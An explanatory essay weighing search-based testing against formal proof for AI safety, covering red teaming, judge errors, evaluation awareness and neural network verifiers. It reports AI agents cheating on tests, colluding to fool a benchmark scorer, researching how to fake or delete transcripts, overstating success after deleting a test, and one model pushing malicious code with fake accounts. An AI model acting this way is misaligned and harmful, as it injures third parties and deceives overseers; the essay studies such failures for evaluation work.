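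Supporters of coverage have responded with better measures. The most prominent, NLC, dates from 2023 and has no threshold. It adds up how much the neurons' activations vary, separately and together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower the NLC score. If two inputs give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that give +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original inputs.

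NLC's developers had suggested ignoring any input that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the inputs. The same four inputs score 62.5 if the small activations come first and 100 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. AFL's edge coverage doesn't have this defect, because once an edge is covered, it stays covered when new inputs are added.

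Researchers still build fuzzers for neural networks, such as the one in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). But Kim and colleagues note that there is no comprehensive benchmark of real neural-network faults. Without one, researchers can't compare coverage measures by counting known bugs, as they can compare ordinary fuzzers using Magma.

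### Following the slope

Unlike the parser's tag check, an image classifier shows whether an input is getting close. It outputs a probability for each class, and these change smoothly as the pixels change. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output.

A simplified example shows how much this helps. The digit images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose changing any pixel by 0.1 moves the network's score by 0.001, up or down depending on the pixel. A tester who knows the gradient can change every pixel in the harmful direction, which moves the score by 784 × 0.001 = 0.784. If the tester picks directions at random, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by only √784 × 0.001 = 0.028. Using the gradient is therefore 28 times as effective, and a random change has only about one chance in a trillion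 of achieving even a quarter of the gradient's effect.

PGD repeats this step and keeps the total change to each pixel within a set limit. DeepXplore also uses gradients, although people remember it for neuron coverage. It starts with an image that several networks all classify as, say, a car, and changes the image to increase

(the other networks' confidence in "car") − λ₁ · (one network's confidence in "car") + λ₂ · (the activation of an unused neuron)

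where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the goals. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the image. KLEE's developers used the same oracle on Unix tools. It misses any mistake that all the networks share. DeepXplore found a failing input about once a second on a laptop. In one case, a driving network that had correctly steered left steered right into a guardrail when DeepXplore made the image slightly darker.

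Gradients can guide a search for failures only if there is a way to measure how close an input is to causing one. Odena and Goodfellow point out that there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to NaN, so coverage may still be the better guide when searching for inputs that produce NaNs.

### Language models as testers

Gradients are also less useful for language models. Text changes in whole words rather than by tiny amounts, outsiders can't see the weights of most leading models, and gradients can't be computed through the websites and programs that an agent uses. Testers have therefore gone back to something more like fuzzing. In automated red teaming, one model writes a situation that might draw out bad behaviour, the model under test responds, and a judge model scores the response. The search then keeps the highest-scoring situations and varies them. In automated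 auditing, models read records of past runs and flag anything that looks wrong.

A red-teaming trial costs far more than a fuzzer run. At the prices Team Atlanta paid in the AI Cyber Challenge, a dollar buys about 51 million runs of a small parser. If a red-teaming trial takes one query to the tested model and one to the judge, and each query costs 4 cents, a dollar buys about 12 trials. Finding a failure that happens once in a million trials would cost 2 cents on average with the fuzzer and $80,000 with red-teaming. Testing agents costs even more, because a single trial takes many queries.

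Investigations are expensive too. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that its investigation of one incident at OpenAI used about $400,000 of API credits.

Unlike fuzzing a parser, testing an agent can also harm people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people outside the test.

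Like a hybrid fuzzer, an auditor can save money by running a cheap check before an expensive one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during tests. A simple scan checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. The search found four incidents. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three, because it left out a set of transcripts that it should have included. Fuzzers can likewise miss bugs in a part of a program for which nobody has written a harness.

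Human testers still provide some of the largest samples. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get AI models to break their rules, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. A fuzzer can test a small parser on 5.7 million inputs in about an hour and a half.

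### When the oracle is wrong

Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that one agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was using. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

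If a judge model decides what counts as cheating, its mistakes matter most when the true rate is low. Suppose that an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, and that the judge catches 90% of real cheats but also flags 1% of honest runs. The measured rate is

0.9 × 0.8% + 0.01 × 99.2% ≈ 1.7%

which is twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged runs are honest. For an agent that cheats half the time, the same judge gives 45.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. These error rates are invented, but any judge with a similar false-alarm rate will have trouble telling the best models apart.

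Searching makes this worse, because a loop that looks for high scores will also find the judge's mistakes. If one attempt in 10,000 produces a real failure, this judge flags about 100 harmless responses for each real one. With a fuzzer, the tester can rerun the input and see whether the program crashes.

An exact oracle can also check the wrong thing. In many cybersecurity tests, an agent passes if it submits a hidden piece of text called a flag. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 such tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions, which left a legitimate pass rate of 26.1%. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Differences in models and set-ups may explain some of the gap, but the earlier audits probably also missed a lot of cheating.

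Agents sometimes attack the oracle itself. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have been isolated from one another, shared a message board and worked together on ways to fool a benchmark's automatic scorer. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. They also researched how to fake or delete their own transcripts, so an auditor can't assume that the record of a run is accurate or complete.

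### Failures that come and go

Developers can save an input that crashes a program and rerun it to find the cause and check their fix. But most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a good response once and a bad one the next time.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that AISI ran 43 times on Claude Mythos 5. In nine runs (21%), the model took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. A tester who had stopped after ten runs would have had about a one in ten chance of seeing nothing wrong. To be reasonably sure that a fix had brought the rate below 1%, AISI would need about 300 runs without a failure.

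The rate also depends on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the shared record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat get accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even an accurate test of agents working alone could therefore reveal little about how they behave in a team.

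### When the system suspects a test

All these problems make testing take more work or give less precise results, but a tester can reduce them with more runs and better judges. More runs don't help if the model behaves differently because it detects signs of a test.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The abstract of the underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

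Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 suggests that a model sometimes acts differently when it considers that it might be in a test, as *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice. The link was strong enough to count in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

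A model's suspicion that it is being tested could greatly affect a risk estimate. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test runs without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. But suppose it suspected a test in 96% of those runs and never misbehaves when it does. Only the other 400 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so all we can say is that its failure rate in that case is probably below 3 in 400, or about 1 in 133. That bound is 25 times weaker. Those 400 runs may also be atypical, since they could be the ones with the least temptation to misbehave. If the model suspected a test every time, no number of runs would give a bound on its failure rate when it suspects nothing.

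This is a worst case, but testers can't easily rule it out. The residual-risk estimates for fuzzers don't help, because they assume that an input has the same effect in a test as in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among the limitations of its assessment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

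A model can also make the opposite mistake. AISI (2026) describes how, in the worst of the nine runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

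Bad behaviour in a test should therefore count even if the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of a failure. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would produce the same result.

One way to avoid this problem is to study real use, where there is no test to recognise. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading oversight, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that it couldn't get to work, then reported that it had converted the set. But this kind of evidence is available only after people have started using the system, and 8,600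 sessions are far too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a million.

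## Does the precedent favour search over proof for AI systems?

The record favours search if the goal is to find as many failures as possible. It is a much poorer guide if the goal is to rule out one rare catastrophe, because fuzzers couldn't do that even for parsers. The argument from precedent goes roughly like this:

1. Symbolic execution and proof promised more than fuzzing. They could derive an input for a given branch, or show that a bug didn't exist.
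2. Fuzzers found far more bugs anyway, because they were cheap and ran on almost anything.
3. AI systems are larger than parsers and harder to model, so tools that reason about them will struggle even more.
4. Money for AI assurance should therefore go to search first.

### How well do the premises hold up?

Symbolic execution promised more, but for decades it could prove things only about small programs. Anyone who had used that record in 2020 to predict what could be proved today would have badly underestimated it, as Claude's proofs for 123 libraries show.

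Fuzzers have found the most bugs, though partly because they had more computing power and more users. SAGE's success on Windows 7, where it ran after other tools, supports running the faster tool first and using the slower one on whatever is left, but it doesn't show how a funder should split the budget.

The size of AI systems makes them harder both to model and to search. A red-teaming trial, at about 8 cents, costs as much as 4 million runs of a small parser. An expensive analysis is therefore easier to justify for a language model, because it has to save far fewer trials to pay for itself. Search is also harder because the oracle is weaker and the model may recognise a test. For whole language models, search is still the better method at present, because red-teaming works to some extent and nobody can run a proof tool on the full network.

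The largest gap in the argument is the step from "found more bugs" to "should get the money first", which assumes that the number of bugs found is what matters. That is reasonable for an image library, where fixing 50 of 60 bugs is a clear improvement, but less so if one of the remaining ten could kill a lot of people.

Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure that a certain failure happens less than once in a billion conversations. By the rule of three, this takes 3 billion tests without a failure, which would cost $240 million at 8 cents each. A large company could afford that. But the result would be unreliable unless the tests resembled real use and the model behaved the same way in both.

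### The case for proof

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) aim to exclude such failures. They want developers of safety-critical AI to give quantitative evidence that the risk is acceptable, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. Red-teamers can find bad behaviour, but they can also miss serious cases. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. In the worst case, someone could plant a backdoor that causes bad behaviour in response to a hidden trigger, and use cryptography to make the backdoor very hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

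Their alternative has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. It produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

For an AI that runs a power grid, the world model could describe how current flows through the lines. The specification could require that no line carries more than its limit. The verifier would check each action before the grid carried it out, without needing to inspect the AI's internal workings.

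Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with blackbox fuzzing at level 4 and fuzzing that also tries to change a system's internal states at level 5. They want at least level 8, where a tester who stops after a finite time knows how much of the system remains uncovered. However, the ranking is based on how much safety each method would provide if it worked. It leaves out how often people get the method to work, and the fuzzing record is evidence about that.

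Advocates of proof also have a precedent in bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Reasoning sometimes works much better than search. But bridge engineers could build their theory on well-understood physics, and no comparable theory exists for how a language model will behave.

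Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They consider passing safety tests necessary but not sufficient. Their main argument is that a computer has a finite number of states, so any safety property that holds in all of them has a proof. If no proof exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it.

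The argument is valid for the proof's model of the computer, but a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find. Failing to prove safety is therefore weaker evidence of danger than the argument implies.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to verify a large language model directly, because its inner workings look too messy. They would use neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, convert the results into ordinary code, and deploy that code with a proof attached. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports progress on the last step: AI systems asked to write code together with a proof succeeded 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. But these figures measure how well AI can write code to a given specification, and don't show that anyone can solve the much harder problem of turning what a language model knows into ordinary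 code.

Proof and search also overlap more than the argument from precedent implies. Tegmark and Omohundro describe finding a proof as a search through strings of symbols, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Checking a candidate is easy, and one proof checker is only 300 lines of Python. Breaking a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. A proof that is 40 binary choices long has about a trillion candidates, but if it splits into two independent halves of 20 choices, there are only about two million in total.

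### Is the world model the missing part?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a library that tests programs on randomly generated inputs and can also call an SMT solver, so he has experience with both approaches. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small language model with a few billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) is far beyond what verification tools can handle. He also thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people spent that time listing the threats they worry about and asking directly whether each is real.

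Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that shows how much this matters. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps. The AI then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 1 in 1,000, this is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. To get 99.9% over 1,000 steps, ε must be about one in a million. The proof can be flawless in all three cases. Someone has to estimate ε, presumably by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, which is a form of testing.

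They reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it helps regulators, who can then challenge the assumptions. They also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably, which requires a world predictable enough to model. That seems less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do.

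Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, defends the approach in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025). She mainly argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can still support a proof. Similarly, she says nobody can predict how ill a new virus would make someone, but a model could check whether any of the virus's proteins might let it enter a human cell. If so, a DNA synthesis machine could block its production. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and it wouldn't cover toxins, which can harm people without infecting them.

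One commenter on Ammann's post called the approach "vaporware" and didn't believe that models of this kind could be both safe and precise enough to be useful. Another asked how anyone would model human psychology, since the approach is meant for AI systems that might exploit it. Ammann concedes that chatbots are a poor fit, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety, and considers power grids and supply chains better candidates. This is a large concession, since many of the AI systems people worry about are language models.

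The dispute about DNA synthesis shows how much a proof's guarantee depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies under Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had a simpler check in mind. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would be provably unable to make anything else. That looks feasible, but the proof would cover only the machine, and the safety of the sequences would depend on the board. Tegmark and Omohundro had promised more in their paper, including biochemical design software that would produce only designs provably safe for humans.

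### Where the debate stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice, a programme that Dalrymple designed. Its aims in 2024 were to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a program that checks a proof before it allows an action.

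The plan has since changed a lot. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the programme stopped selecting teams to develop specialised AI for proofs. General models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls which network traffic gets through.

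By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely, as she wrote in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme, which she now directs, moved the £18 million for specialised AI into tools for modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity its first application. Like Tolmach and Klaus, she expects the hard part to shift to the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check especially carefully.

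The critics and the supporters have each been partly right. Proofs became easy to produce sooner than even Dalrymple expected, but world models and specifications for open-ended situations are still missing. The programme has moved towards software, where these are easiest to write. Hatfield-Dodds also likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, though he doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety. Both sides want a mix of methods, but they still disagree about whether guarantees can ever cover a general-purpose AI acting in the world.

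### Neural network verifiers

Some verifiers for small neural networks already combine search and proof. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier gives the right answer for every image that differs only slightly from a given one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a verifier called NNV that first tries a fixed number of inputs. If none of them disproves the claim, NNV attempts a rough proof, then more exact ones until it succeeds or runs out of time. The competition's winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, also usually starts with a quick search for a counterexample.

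A tiny network is enough to show the steps. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons of a common type called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 0.5)

The output is y = a − b, and the verifier has to prove that y never exceeds 0.6.

1. **Attack.** It tries some inputs. Both x = 0.5 and x = 1 give y = 0.5, and nothing gives more than 0.6.
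2. **Bound propagation.** It replaces each neuron with a straight line that the neuron can't cross. On this range, a is never above (x + 1)/2 and b is never below (x − 0.5)/2. The difference between the two lines is 0.75, so y is at most 0.75. That isn't good enough.
3. **Branch and bound.** It splits the range at x = 0 and computes new bounds for each half. If x is negative, both neurons output 0, so y is 0. If x is positive, a equals x and b is at least x − 0.5, so y is at most 0.5. The claim holds in both halves, which completes the proof.

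The verifier can choose the slope of some of these lines. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses gradients to find slopes that give tight bounds, and keeps splitting wherever the bounds are still too loose.

Each ReLU acts like a program branch, so path explosion is a problem here too. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of on and off neurons. The bounds help because they can settle a huge number of combinations at once. Driller also searches first and reasons about what is left, but its solver only looks for more inputs. By contrast, a neural network verifier that finishes produces either an input that breaks the claim or a proof that none exists.

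### How large a network can they handle?

Seven tools competed in the final evaluation of VNN-COMP 2025, on 25 sets of problems. alpha-beta-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. SobolBox, the only tool that relied entirely on sampling and optimisation, came last.

This result isn't a fair test of search against proof. SobolBox entered only nine of the 25 sets, but the score was a sum over all of them. The winning team had also proposed at least seven of the sets. The scoring favours proof too, because a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. A tool that reports "no counterexample exists" after a failed search gains points on average only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time.

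These are some of the networks in the competition:

| Problem set | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classify sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classify small images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classify small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | Classify photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

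The tools didn't necessarily solve every problem on these networks. The VGGNet16 problems also allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and a claim about one pixel is much easier to prove. Progress on ACAS Xu is clearer. The original proofs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished, while the competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

The ViT networks are transformers, the same general design as language models, but their makers had to keep them small enough to verify. They classify only about 60% of unmodified images correctly, and the claims allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. A language model with three billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 40,000 times larger than these networks. The next competition is planned for July 2026 in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

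The safeNLP set comes closest to a language model safety problem. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then decides, for example, whether the sentence asks if the user is talking to a robot. The verifier tries to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in a box that contains many rewordings of the same question. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new rewording could fall outside the box. Kaulen and colleagues suggest using such networks as verified filters for larger systems, which seems more realistic than verifying the larger systems.

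### A possible division of labour

Search is best for wide exploration, when nobody knows what the failures will look like. The evidence for this comes from AI systems themselves, since human red-teamers, automated testers and scans of old transcripts have all found real failures in current models. Predictions about how the search will go come mostly from fuzzing. If each new batch of failures requires twice as much effort as the last, as Böhme and Falk found for bugs, extra effort will soon find few new failures. Nobody knows whether language models follow the same pattern.

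Reasoning is more useful for narrow conditions that search is unlikely to hit, such as the parser's tag check or a hidden trigger in a model. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt starts with three particular words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Random prompts would hit the trigger about once in 125 trillion tries, which would cost around $10 trillion at 8 cents per try.

But the parser's tag is written in its code, where a solver can use it. A language model's trigger is spread over billions of parameters, and no existing tool can reliably read it out. The evidence from neural networks is limited to small ones. SoundnessBench, a VNN-COMP problem set, contains failures planted so that standard gradient attacks would have trouble finding them. It was built to catch verifiers that wrongly report a network as safe, so it shows that such failures can exist, but not that a verifier could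 find one in a language model. Cryptographic backdoors could defeat reasoning too, much as hashes defeat constraint solvers. For now, the case for using reasoning to find triggers in language models rests mostly on analogy.

Proof works best for small components around the model, such as its sandbox, firewall and permission checker. The precedent applies directly to these components because they are ordinary software. The evidence includes the proofs for the 123 libraries and an earlier DARPA programme, HACMS. According to Ammann, the verified components from HACMS, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

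The specification can also be fairly simple. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced AI controls a machine and a simpler, trusted controller stands by. A monitor only has to check that the trusted controller could still recover if it took over within the next two steps, so nobody has to prove that the AI always acts safely. This works if someone can define which states are recoverable, which is realistic for a power grid but much harder for an agent that sends emails.

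The claim that proofs about the components would make the whole system safe still rests only on analogy. A verified firewall that blocked all internet traffic would have kept Claude Mythos 5 from submitting malicious code to a real software project during AISI's test. But many agents need internet access to do their work, and if the firewall had let Mythos 5 reach the project's website, it would have let the malicious code through even if the firewall met its specification.
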